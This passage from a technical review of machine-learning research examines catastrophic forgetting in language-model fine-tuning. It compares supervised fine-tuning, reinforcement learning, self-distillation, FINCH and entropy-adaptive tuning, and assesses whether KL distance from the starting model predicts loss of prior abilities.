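The same restriction limits what RL can teach. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 5 answers has about a 0.5 percent chance of containing a correct one, and a group of 64 about 6 percent. When every answer in the group is wrong, they all get the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

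### Learning from demonstrations on-policy

Often a developer has good example answers but no program that can check new ones. Shenfeld, Damani, Hübotter and Agrawal (2026) proposed a method for this case, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. The model acts as its own teacher by reading the example answer first. For a prompt x with example answer y\*, one round of training goes as follows:

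1. The model in training, called the student, writes its own answer ŷ to x without seeing y\*.
2. A second copy of the model, the teacher, gets both x and y\*. It reads the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position of the student's answer, by reducing

   L = Σₜ KL(π_teacher(· | x, y\*, ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁))

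4. The teacher's weights move a small step α towards the student's:

   θ_teacher ← (1 − α) θ_teacher + α θ

Suppose the student has written "The reaction is" and assigns "endothermic" a probability of 0.8 and "exothermic" 0.2. The teacher is given an example answer that explains why the reaction gives off heat, so it assigns them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence at this token is 0.7 log(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.8) = 0.58, and training corrects the student there. At tokens where the example makes no difference, their probabilities match, so training leaves the student unchanged. Ordinary SFT would also have trained the student to reproduce the example's wording.

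The slow update in step 4 keeps the teacher close to the starting model for a while. After 100 updates, the starting weights make up 37 percent of the teacher with α = 0.01 and 0.6 percent with α = 0.05.

The method depends on how well the model can use an example in its prompt, and it is slower than SFT because the student has to write answers. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) reports that training takes 1.9 times the resources of SFT. It also notes that the published formula for SDFT mistakenly reverses the two distributions in the KL divergence. SDFT's developers have since confirmed that their experiments used the order shown here.

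### Supervised fine-tuning with gentler settings

Joshi and colleagues attribute most of the reported forgetting to the choice of learning rate and batch size. They dispute the explanation that SFT causes forgetting because it trains a model on answers the model didn't generate.

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on the tool-use task for two epochs, with three seeds per setting. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64, SFT raised the tool-use score from 41.24 to 67.35 percent, but the average on six other benchmarks fell from 64.97 to 54.26. At 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, the tool-use score was 66.32 and the average was 63.54. The second setting therefore scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but about 9.3 points higher on the other benchmarks. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so a developer who looked only at that score would have picked the first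 setting over a difference of one question.

SDFT reached 67.35 on tool use with an average of 64.39, so gentler SFT closed most but not quite all of the retention gap.

They then repeated four of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, using the released data and tests. They left out Countdown because the released answers for SFT contain no written reasoning. This is also a reason to discount the original study's Countdown results for SFT. Each cell gives the gain on the target task, then the average change on the other tasks, both in percentage points.

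| Model and target task | SFT, original setting | SFT, gentler setting | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / −33.0 | 12.1 / +0.6 | 12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / −25.9 | 18.2 / −1.6 | 21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / −24.0 | 6.2 / −2.7 | 8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / −20.8 | 24.6 / −3.9 | 21.6 / −0.3 |

The first row shows the case where SFT had forgotten the most. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, SFT matched GRPO's gain without forgetting anything. It also learned more than it had at the original setting, so the forgetting at that setting wasn't a tradeoff for better learning.

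The other rows are less favourable to SFT. On the 1B model, GRPO learned more from the MMLU questions than SFT did and retained more. On IFEval, gentler SFT gained 3.2 points less than GRPO on the 8B model. On the 1B model, it gained 3.0 points more than GRPO but forgot 3.6 points more. GRPO's trade-off may be better than the table shows, because Joshi and colleagues adjusted SFT's settings but ran GRPO at only one setting per task.

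The learning rate in the original experiments is uncertain. Chen and colleagues report 5 × 10⁻⁶ for their 7B and 8B models, but their released training script uses 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT. In reruns at the script's rate, SFT on the 8B model lost 33.0 and 25.9 points, close to the published 38.5 and 27.8, so the original experiments probably used that rate too. The reruns trained GRPO at 5 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of SFT's rate on the 8B model and a twentieth on the 1B model. If the original experiments had the same imbalance, their SFT and GRPO runs differed in learning rate as well as in whether the data was on-policy.

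### Why lower rates failed before

Chen and colleagues had also tried a smaller learning rate and reported that SFT then fell short on the target task. The batch size may explain the difference. AdamW, the optimizer in both studies, rescales the gradients so that each update changes a weight by roughly the learning rate. The total distance the weights can move therefore depends on the learning rate times the number of updates.

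Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 gives eight times as many updates per epoch. In the 8B MMLU case, each update was a fifth of the original size, so the weights could move 1.6 times as far in total. In the earlier test, the lower learning rate was a tenth of the higher one. If the batch size stayed the same, ten epochs at the lower rate allowed only half as much movement as two epochs at the higher one, so the model may not have trained enough.

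The row for IFEval at 8B fits this explanation. There the gentler setting used a tenth of the learning rate but only four times as many updates, and it lost more of its gain than in any other row. If total movement limits learning, many small steps seem to do less damage than a few large ones that cover the same distance. Joshi and colleagues also tracked how far the weights moved during training and found no clear difference between runs that forgot heavily and runs that didn't.

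The two studies also used different data. The earlier test of learning rates used Self-SFT, while the reruns trained on answers from the larger model. Nobody has repeated the Self-SFT or Iterative-SFT experiments with small batches and low learning rates, so we don't know whether regenerating the answers would still help much.

### Self-distillation after tuning

In their main experiment, Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with SDFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes for each method, and two values of α for SDFT, then picked the setting with the best sum of gain and retention. Besides chemistry and tool use, they trained on questions from the Multistate Bar Examination, a US test for lawyers. They widened the retention tests to nine categories by adding maths and two kinds of safety test.

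| Target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | SDFT gain | SDFT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar examination | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SDFT and SFT were about equal on chemistry and tool use. On the bar examination, SDFT learned more and forgot about half as much. The gap is wider among settings that lost at most 3 points, where the best SDFT setting gained 18.5 points and the best SFT setting gained 7.3. Results on the 14B model were similar. SFT had a slightly better balance between learning and forgetting on tool use, but on the bar examination it gained 19.9 points and lost 5.3, while SDFT gained 24.6 and lost 3.0.

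SDFT was also less sensitive to its settings. As the learning rate rose, its forgetting went from mild to severe more gradually than SFT's, and at the highest rates it usually forgot less. This helps developers who can do only a few trial runs. But SDFT could still forget badly at settings that gave good scores on the target task, so on-policy training didn't remove the need to check retention.

Some individual scores fell more than the averages in the table. After chemistry training with the chosen SFT setting, the IFEval score fell from 73.3 to 64.2, but a rise in the coding score from 60.1 to 65.9 offset much of that loss in the average. SDFT's IFEval score fell further, to 57.7.

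Scores fell most on tests that require the model to write an answer. At the highest learning rate, they fell by 20 to 49 points, depending on task and method, compared with 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. This may partly explain why SFT's losses look so large in the study by Chen and colleagues, which used only written answers. It also suggests that harsh settings damage how a model responds more than what it knows.

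Lowering the learning rate and batch size also reduced forgetting when the model learned one task after another. Joshi and colleagues trained it on chemistry and then on tool use. When they used SFT with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 32 in both stages, the model forgot much of its chemistry. When they lowered the learning rate to 10⁻⁵ and the batch size to 16 in the second stage only, it learned tool use and kept both its chemistry and its general abilities about as well as with SDFT.

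### The conflict with the frontiers

These results cast less doubt on the comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues. They compared the best trade-offs from a wide range of settings, so a single overly high learning rate can't explain why SFT did poorly. The learning rates for the two methods also overlapped, so RL didn't benefit from much smaller steps.

In chemistry, the two studies contradict each other. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the SFT runs on the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 and report that high accuracy came with substantial forgetting at every size. Joshi and colleagues trained the same two models on questions from the same source and more than doubled the 7B model's score, from 33.9 to 68.6 percent, with an average loss of 1.4 points. They used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16 for two epochs, all values included in the earlier study's grid.

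The added retention tests don't explain it either. On the six kinds of ability the earlier study covered, the average loss was only about 0.8 points. The studies may differ in their example answers and in what accuracy they count as high. Joshi and colleagues also couldn't reproduce as much forgetting from SFT as the paper that introduced SDFT reported, even when they chose settings by target score alone, and they don't know why.

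The frontiers are still the best evidence that RL has an advantage beyond a well-chosen learning rate, especially in maths, where SFT lost the most. Joshi and colleagues didn't train on maths problems, and they ran no RL on chemistry or tool use. But their results show that off-policy data needn't cause severe forgetting, and that the large gaps on the 8B Llama model came mostly from SFT's settings.

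The maths result could also be due to the training answers, because DeepSeek-R1 writes long chains of reasoning that are very different from what a 3B Qwen model would write. An SFT run on correct solutions from the RL-trained model would separate the effect of the answers from that of the method.

### Adapting the learning rate to the loss

Lin and colleagues (2026) argued in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a small learning rate can reduce forgetting while keeping the score on the target task about the same. This doesn't hold for every task. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the recommended small rate on invented facts about 200 fictional authors, and the models learned only about half as much as they did with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

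Their alternative, called FINCH, changes the learning rate during training. It rests on an upper bound for the damage that one update can do. The change in an old answer's log-probability is at most about proportional to the size of the step, which is the learning rate η times the length of the gradient. The length of the gradient is in turn at most proportional to the square root of the current loss L on the new data. Together, with constants C₁ and C₂ that depend on the network, this gives

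rise in old loss ≤ C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

With a fixed learning rate, the bound is highest when the loss is high, which is usually at the start of training. FINCH keeps the main term roughly constant by setting

η = η_base/√L̄

where L̄ is a moving average of recent losses, with an upper limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ on η. If η_base is 10⁻⁵, a loss of 4 gives a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the rate rises to the limit as the loss falls to 0.04.

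The table gives accuracy on questions about the fictional authors, with the average change on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, IFEval and MMLU.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, accuracy | Change in prior abilities | Llama-3-8B, accuracy | Change in prior abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| SFT, small learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
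| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

Models trained with FINCH learned as much as those trained with SFT, and Qwen forgot almost nothing. FINCH uses the ordinary SFT loss on a fixed set of answers, so this result is further evidence that a model can learn from off-policy data without forgetting much. FINCH is also useful for teaching new facts. RL has little to offer there, because a model that wasn't trained on any text about an author will rarely generate correct facts about them to reward.

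The comparison probably overstates how much FINCH improves on well-tuned SFT. Prashant and colleagues chose the other methods' settings by target score alone, a practice Joshi and colleagues warn against. The small learning rate was a fixed recommendation, and the table has no runs between the two extremes. A moderate rate with small batches might have come closer to FINCH. Prashant and colleagues also acknowledge that the bound only motivates the schedule, since the actual damage could be far below it.

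### Whose answers the model learns from

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that SFT also does worse when its answers don't suit the model. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning benchmarks. RL raised its average score on those benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. They then ran SFT on one correct solution per problem, taken either from the larger Qwen3-14B or from the model that RL had just produced. Both SFT models improved at maths about as much as the RL model did. On the other benchmarks, both scored lower than the RL model, but the one trained on the RL model's solutions scored higher than the one trained on Qwen3-14B's. Training on a mix of 70 percent RL-model solutions and 30 percent Qwen3-14B solutions worked better still.

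The amount of data also mattered. RL had used eight attempts at each problem, while SFT had used only one solution. When SFT used as many examples as there were attempts in the RL run (about 138,000, counting wrong ones), it did about as well as RL on the other benchmarks. SFT on a mixture of that size, with 90 percent of the data from the RL model, did better than RL. This doesn't avoid the work of RL training, though, because most of the data come from a model already trained with RL.

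The study measures how far maths training carries over to other tasks, which isn't quite the same as forgetting, and its results seem to partly reflect the format of answers. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the starting model scored only 9.2 percent, and SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions lowered that to 1.1 percent. Random guessing would score around 10 percent, so the scoring program must have failed to read many of the responses.

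Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on maths solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B got worse on every benchmark outside maths, while Qwen3-14B got worse on many and improved on some. The researchers think the solutions suited Qwen better because a related model wrote them. This is plausible, but the Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned and the Qwen model had not, so Gemma also had more to lose. The study used only one learning rate for each method, 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for RL, so it is weak evidence about which method forgets less.

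The study by Cheng and colleagues is better evidence that RL can cause forgetting too. Training on the same maths problems with GRPO improved both models at maths, but on many other tasks it helped one and harmed the other. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a change in the model's preferred solution strategies. RL favours strategies that work on the training problems, so the model may rarely use a strategy that a different task needs. In 16 attempts at each question, the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 different strategies before RL and 2.66 afterwards.

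An ordinary accuracy score can miss this kind of loss. After RL, the models solved more maths problems at the first attempt, but often solved fewer within 1,024 attempts than the starting model did. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the Qwen model could rarely solve before training, its success rate within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent, although it had trained only on maths.

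## Does distance from the starting model explain forgetting?

A fine-tuned model's distance from its starting model is a fairly good guide to forgetting when runs share a starting model and a target task, but a poor one across different tasks. This is a weaker claim than the one Shenfeld and colleagues make. They propose that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it changes the model's answers less. They measure the change as KL(π0‖π), averaged over prompts from the target task, and report that it predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. If that were true in general, a developer could estimate forgetting without any old data.

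### A toy task with many right answers

Most of the evidence comes from a small image classifier, because training language models hundreds of times is expensive. The classifier has ten outputs and two tasks. In ParityMNIST, it sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. In FashionMNIST, it recognizes ten kinds of clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the classifier on 500 images from each task, then fine-tuned it on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

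Because many answers are right, two models can be equally accurate but lie at different distances from the starting model. Suppose every even digit is a right answer for a certain picture, and the starting model gives each one a probability of 0.2. A fine-tuned model that keeps these probabilities has a KL(π0‖π) of 0. A model that gives 0.96 to the digit 0 and 0.01 to each of the other four is also always right, but its KL(π0‖π) is 2.08.

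SFT pushed the classifier towards arbitrary choices of this kind. One set of labels used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Another picked 0 or 4 at random for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. GRPO rewarded any digit of the right parity. Each method, run at 15 learning rates, produced about 500 models, including copies saved during training.

SFT forgot more than RL at the same accuracy, as in the language models. But when Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL(π0‖π), all the methods fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The two sets of SFT labels produced different gain-retention frontiers, but the results for both fell on the same curve.

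In the language models, distance from the starting model explained 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). The paper attributes the rest to noise in the estimates, noting that the errors of the fit average zero. But the errors of an ordinary least-squares fit always average zero, whether the remaining variation comes from noise or from a cause the fit leaves out.

### Weaker predictors

Shenfeld and colleagues tried several other ways to predict forgetting on the toy task:

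| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π0‖π) | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π0) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the output distributions | 0.80 |
| Squared-distance measure (L2) between the output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations, L2 | 0.55 |
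| Change in internal activations, L1 | 0.52 |

Changes in the model's answers predicted forgetting much better than changes in its weights did, even when the weight measure took the old task into account. The two directions of KL predicted forgetting almost equally well, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

The number of weights that changed did not predict forgetting. Other researchers had reported that RL changes only a small share of the weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to bfloat16, a number format too coarse to record very small updates. With a finer format, the models performed the same, but the updates were no longer sparse. The rank of the weight change didn't predict forgetting either, because every method produced full-rank changes.

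The paper also examines single training steps. The more a step changed the model's answers on the digit task, the more likely it was to point in a direction that raised the loss on clothing. This makes it less likely that distance and forgetting are related only because both grow during training. But the paper doesn't include this analysis, or a table of rival predictors, for language models.

### Training on the closest correct labels

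If distance from the starting model determines forgetting, SFT should forget little when its labels are close to what the model already predicts. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the always-correct label distribution closest to the starting model for each digit image, and drew SFT labels from it. Training on these labels gave a better trade-off between learning the new task and retaining the old one than RL did. In another test, SFT on answers from an RL-trained classifier matched that classifier on both tasks.

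These experiments are better evidence than a correlation because changing the labels changed forgetting as predicted. They show that SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL on this task. But labels close to the model's own predictions also produce smaller errors during training, so the experiments can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of smaller errors.

### Why filtering keeps the model close

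A simple calculation explains which labels are closest. Suppose the starting model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5 and three correct answers with probabilities 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. If we sample many answers and keep only the correct ones, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Every correct answer has become twice as likely, so writing p for the starting distribution and q for the filtered one,

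KL(q‖p) = log 2 = 0.69

No other distribution that is always correct has a lower value. Other ways of being always correct cost more:

| Distribution over the three correct answers | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (filtered) | 0.69 |
| One third each | 0.93 |
| Always the most common | 1.20 |
| Always the rarest | 3.00 |

The general result follows from splitting the divergence into two parts. If S is the set of correct answers and q never leaves it,

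KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p(· | S)) − log p(S)

The last term depends only on how often the starting model was right. The other term is zero when q keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, as filtering does. SFT on answers from another source doesn't tend to preserve these proportions, and may train the model to prefer the correct answer it originally gave least often.

RL repeats this filtering as the model changes. In the theorem of Shenfeld and colleagues, each round filters the model's current answers and then fits the model to what remains. The process converges to the always-correct policy with the lowest KL(π‖π0), under these assumptions:

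- There are finitely many possible answers, and the reward is 0 or 1.
- The policies that the model can represent form an exponential family, a class of distributions with a particularly simple geometry.
- At least one of those policies is always correct.
- Each round fits the filtered answers exactly, or with errors that add up to a finite total.

The paper acknowledges that neural networks don't generally satisfy the second assumption, so a real model may not reach the closest solution. Policy-gradient training doesn't satisfy the last assumption either, because it takes a small step in each round instead of fitting the answers exactly. If the model has a separate adjustable score for every answer, each step raises a correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability. In the example, the score of the most common correct answer at first rises six times as fast as that of the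 rarest. By the time the model is right 90 percent of the time, the correct answers have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.18 and 0.05, and KL(π‖π0) is 0.41, compared with a minimum of 0.37 for that success rate. With unlimited training, the model would give only the most common correct answer. RL therefore tends to stay close to the starting model, but it doesn't find the closest solution even in this simple case.

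### The two directions of the divergence

The theorem is about minimizing KL(π‖π0), but the empirical result uses KL(π0‖π). *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) points out this mismatch and derives a counterpart to the theory that uses KL(π0‖π) and compares policies with the same success rate.

The mismatch matters less than it seems because, for any fixed success rate below 100 percent, the same policy minimises KL in both directions. That policy keeps the correct answers in their original proportions to one another, and does the same for the wrong answers. At 90 percent success in the example, it gives 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09 to the correct answers and 0.10 to the wrong one, so KL(π‖π0) is 0.37 and KL(π0‖π) is 0.51. If the network can't represent this policy, different policies can minimise the two directions. At 100 percent success, KL(π0‖π) is infinite for every policy, because each gives zero probability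 to an answer that the starting model sometimes gave.

There is a larger gap between the theory and the results for language models. Chen and colleagues tested Self-SFT, which trains on correct answers sampled from the starting model. In the theory, these are the always-correct answers closest to the starting model, and on the digit task SFT on such labels forgot less than RL. But in the 1B Llama model trained on MMLU, Self-SFT caused severe forgetting and GRPO caused almost none.

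Self-SFT moved the model much further from its starting point than the training data required. KL(π0‖π) was 39.3 after Self-SFT and 4.1 after GRPO. Self-SFT used at most five answers per question, a poor sample of what the model might have written, and two epochs at a high learning rate may have made the model copy those particular answers. Keeping the training data close to the starting model therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained model stays close.

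### One mode or two

Chen and colleagues explain forgetting by the distance from the ideal final model instead of the starting one. If π\* is that ideal model, SFT on its answers minimizes KL(π\*‖π), and RL with a KL penalty minimizes KL(π‖π\*). Minimizing KL(π\*‖π) makes a model cover everything π\* does, while minimizing KL(π‖π\*) lets it concentrate on one part and ignore the rest. This suggests that RL should cause more forgetting than SFT, but they found that it causes less.

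They explored the puzzle with one-dimensional bell curves. The ideal distribution has a large old mode at −3, representing prior knowledge, and a smaller new mode at 3.5, representing the target task. SFT trains only on samples from the new mode, while RL trains on samples from the model being trained. They measured forgetting as the drop in the share of the old mode that the model covers, and stopped training when coverage of the new mode had risen by 0.9.

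When the model was a single bell curve, SFT forgot less than RL, with a drop of 0.64 compared with 0.70. A single curve can reach the new mode only by moving or stretching, and SFT stretched it more. When the model had two curves, one on the old mode and a spare one at 0.5, RL forgot less. It moved the spare curve to the new mode and left the old one mostly unchanged, while SFT also took probability away from the old mode, causing a drop of 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the two-curve case, since it already has many ways of answering.

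The simulation has a familiar weakness, which is that SFT and RL used different learning rates (0.15 and 0.01). At 0.01, SFT failed to learn the new mode in the 1,000 steps allowed. RL forgot too, increasingly damaging the old mode when the new mode was further from the spare curve, at distances from 4 to 6.

### What happens to the old mode's share

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyzes the two-mode case mathematically and distinguishes two kinds of damage. In mass forgetting, the model stops using the old mode, and in old-component drift, it still uses the old mode but changes its shape.

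Suppose the modes don't overlap and the model gives a share β of its probability to the old one. With only new data, the SFT loss is then, up to a constant,

log(1/(1 − β)) + KL(new data‖new mode of the model)

The share term is 1.39 at β = 0.75, 0.69 at β = 0.5, and 0 at β = 0. SFT therefore keeps lowering β even if the model already represents both modes perfectly, because the data contain only the new mode and any probability on the old one raises the loss. The old mode keeps its shape, but the model no longer generates from it.

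For RL, they assume an ideal model that gives the old mode a share α. The corresponding term is

β log(β/α) + (1 − β) log((1 − β)/(1 − α))

This is zero at β = α and positive elsewhere, so training preserves the old mode's share. If the modes overlap, RL can still disturb the old mode's shape, but only slightly when the modes are far apart. The proof measures the overlap of two equal bell curves δ standard deviations apart as exp(−δ²/8), which falls from 0.61 at δ = 2 to 0.01 at δ = 6.

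But RL's target here is a mixture that already contains the old behaviour, while SFT's target contains only the new. If SFT trained on that mixture, its loss would also be lowest at β = α. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, likewise note that the comparison depends on the targets as well as the objectives. This analysis also doesn't explain why RL forgot little in the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, where the objective had no KL penalty and so no term that favoured old behaviour.

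On-policy data alone isn't enough to protect the old mode. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that TTT-Discover, an RL method that strongly favours the highest rewards, can still make a model lose that mode if nothing keeps the model close enough to its earlier behaviour.

The model also leaves out prompts. A real language model can give a maths answer to a maths question and a chat reply to a greeting, so the two don't have to compete for probability. Mass forgetting becomes a problem when a language model also uses the new behaviour on old prompts. This could have happened to the 8B Llama model that lost every AlpacaEval comparison after SFT on number puzzles.

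### Correct answers in a particular style

Liang and colleagues show how SFT can cause errors even when every training answer is right. They study a simple classifier with several ways to express each answer, such as "4", "four" and "The answer is 4". The SFT teacher uses some expressions more often than others, but the RL reward does not depend on which expression is used.

For example, suppose the correct answer to a question is no, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 and "no" and "nope" 0.275 each. The model picks the single most likely expression, so it answers "yes", even though the negative answers have a higher total probability of 0.55. A teacher that strongly favors one positive expression, but only weakly favors one negative expression over others, can create this kind of error, and the change can carry over to prompts from an earlier task.

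In this analysis, the model starts with no errors on the earlier task. SFT introduces some, which disappear if training continues long enough with small steps, while RL introduces none. The gap in the averaged updates also disappears if the teacher has no stylistic preference or if the prompts centre on zero, so that the drift has no consistent direction.

This could explain why arbitrary but correct labels caused forgetting on the digit task. However, RL's perfect retention depends on the starting model using every way of expressing an answer equally often. Language models don't start that way, and the study includes only theory and simulations.

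### Tokens that the model confidently disbelieves

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that forgetting is caused by individual training tokens it calls "confident conflicts". The model gives such a token very low probability and gives almost all of the probability to a different one. For example, it may predict "ball" where the training answer has "truncated icosahedron". These tokens are much more common in answers written by people or other models than in on-policy answers.

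The study identifies them by combining low probability with low entropy. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its predictions:

H = − Σ P(v) log P(v)

summed over all possible next tokens v. It is zero if the model is certain and high if many tokens seem plausible.

Diao and colleagues tested the idea by removing the loss on tokens that were in the lowest 15 percent for both probability and entropy. This nearly eliminated forgetting on their tests, but it may also have reduced learning. When they instead removed the 15 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability, the maths score ended at 65.6, below the starting model's 68.3. Removing an equal number of other low-probability tokens would be a useful control, but they don't report one.

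EAFT replaces the hard cut-off by multiplying each token's loss by its entropy, scaled from 0 to 1. The training data were about 19,000 correct maths solutions written by a much larger Qwen model. Each cell gives the average maths score, followed by the change in the average score on three general tests: MMLU, IFEval and a Chinese test of pronouns.

| Method | Qwen3, 4B | Qwen2.5, 32B | GLM-4, 9B |
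|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.3 / 0 | 43.8 / 0 | 34.5 / 0 |
| SFT | 69.4 / −4.6 | 66.5 / −3.2 | 40.1 / −6.0 |
| SFT with a KL constraint | 69.0 / −1.5 | 53.6 / −3.9 | 36.7 / −6.1 |
| EAFT | 69.3 / −1.0 | 65.5 / −1.1 | 39.4 / −3.9 |

EAFT learned nearly as much as SFT and forgot less on all three models. The 32B result is the most useful, because SFT raised the 4B model's maths score by only about one point. EAFT still lost 3.9 points on GLM, so confident conflicts probably don't explain all of the forgetting there. The paper acknowledges that EAFT would make it harder to correct a model that is confidently wrong.

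Researchers could test the conflict account against the distance account. Suppose training raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5. The smallest possible KL(π0‖π) is 0.64, whether the starting model put nearly all the remaining probability on one other token or spread it over 99. Distance alone gives no reason to expect more damage when the starting model was confident in one other token, but the conflict account does.

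Diao and colleagues attribute the extra damage to larger gradients, but entropy changes gradient size only modestly. The gradient with respect to the model's output scores has a length of about 1.4 when the target token has one strong rival token and 1.0 when it has 99 weak ones. The target token's low probability affects gradient size more, and it is low in both cases. Confident conflicts also don't make forgetting inevitable, since Joshi and colleagues eliminated it in one of Chen's SFT experiments by changing the learning rate and batch size, without removing any tokens.

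### Where the distance fails to predict forgetting

Chen and colleagues tested the relation on their own smaller models, using KL(π0‖π) as the distance and estimating it from 100 examples per task. Across all 18 combinations of model, method and task, the correlation between this distance and forgetting was only 0.52 (R² = 0.27 in a linear fit). The table shows the drop in other abilities in percentage points, followed by KL(π0‖π).

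| Model | Target task | GRPO | Self-SFT | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | IFEval | 1.6 / 2.6 | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 |
| | MMLU | 0.3 / 4.1 | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 |
| | Countdown | −0.6 / 70.6 | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1254.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | IFEval | 0.6 / 1.5 | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 |
| | MMLU | 0.5 / 0.4 | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 |
| | Countdown | 0.9 / 34.9 | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 |

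Much of the weakness in the correlation comes from mixing tasks. Llama moved further from the starting model with GRPO on Countdown (70.6) than with SFT on instruction following (61.1), but it forgot nothing after GRPO and lost 26.2 points after SFT. Within each target task, the correlation is much higher, at 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown.

But each of these higher values is based on six runs and mostly reflects the large gap between GRPO and the two kinds of SFT. In four of the six pairs of SFT and Self-SFT runs on the same model and task, the model that moved further forgot less. Distance therefore separates mild runs from harmful ones here, but it doesn't show which of the harmful runs forgot more.

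*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct contradiction. After training on science questions, the RL version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct kept more of its prior abilities than the SFT version, even though its KL divergence from the starting model was larger.

They suggest that RL preserves the model's internal circuits better than SFT does. A circuit here is a set of attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. They found circuits by replacing the activity of individual heads with activity from an altered question and looking for the heads that changed the answer. RL kept about 68 percent of the 297 heads in the starting model's circuit, and SFT kept 52 percent.

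This is weak evidence against the original claim. The paper defines the divergence on prompts from the retention tests, whereas the claim concerns prompts from the target task, and it reports no values for the divergence. The RL run also started from the SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL. The researchers looked for circuits using chemistry questions, which belong to the target task, so the surviving heads may not be the ones that support the old abilities.

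### Cause or proxy?

Distance measured on target-task prompts can't determine forgetting by itself, because it contains no information about old prompts. In the two-weight model from the first section, moving the output on the input (1, 1) from 1 to 3 shifts the old answer by 1. Moving the output on (0, 1) from 0 to 3 is a larger change on the new task but leaves the old answer unchanged.

Divergence on old prompts is more firmly connected to forgetting. By a standard inequality, the probability of a correct answer to an old question can fall by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence on that question. If the divergence is 0.02, the probability can fall by at most 10 percentage points. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a related bound for whole tasks and concludes that limiting how much a model changes on the current task can prevent forgetting only if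 the new data are close enough to the old.

Even on old prompts, a model can diverge a lot from the starting model without forgetting. For example, a model that starts writing "The answer is 4" instead of "4" has changed its answers a lot without becoming less accurate. This could explain how the RL model in the circuit study moved further from its starting model but forgot less.

KL(π0‖π) on target-task prompts is therefore best seen as a proxy for forgetting. It probably works when the same amount of change on the new task causes a similar amount of change on old tasks in each run, which is more likely if the runs share a starting model and training prompts. This relationship can vary greatly between tasks, as the results for Countdown and instruction following suggest. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger change on the new task disrupts old abilities.

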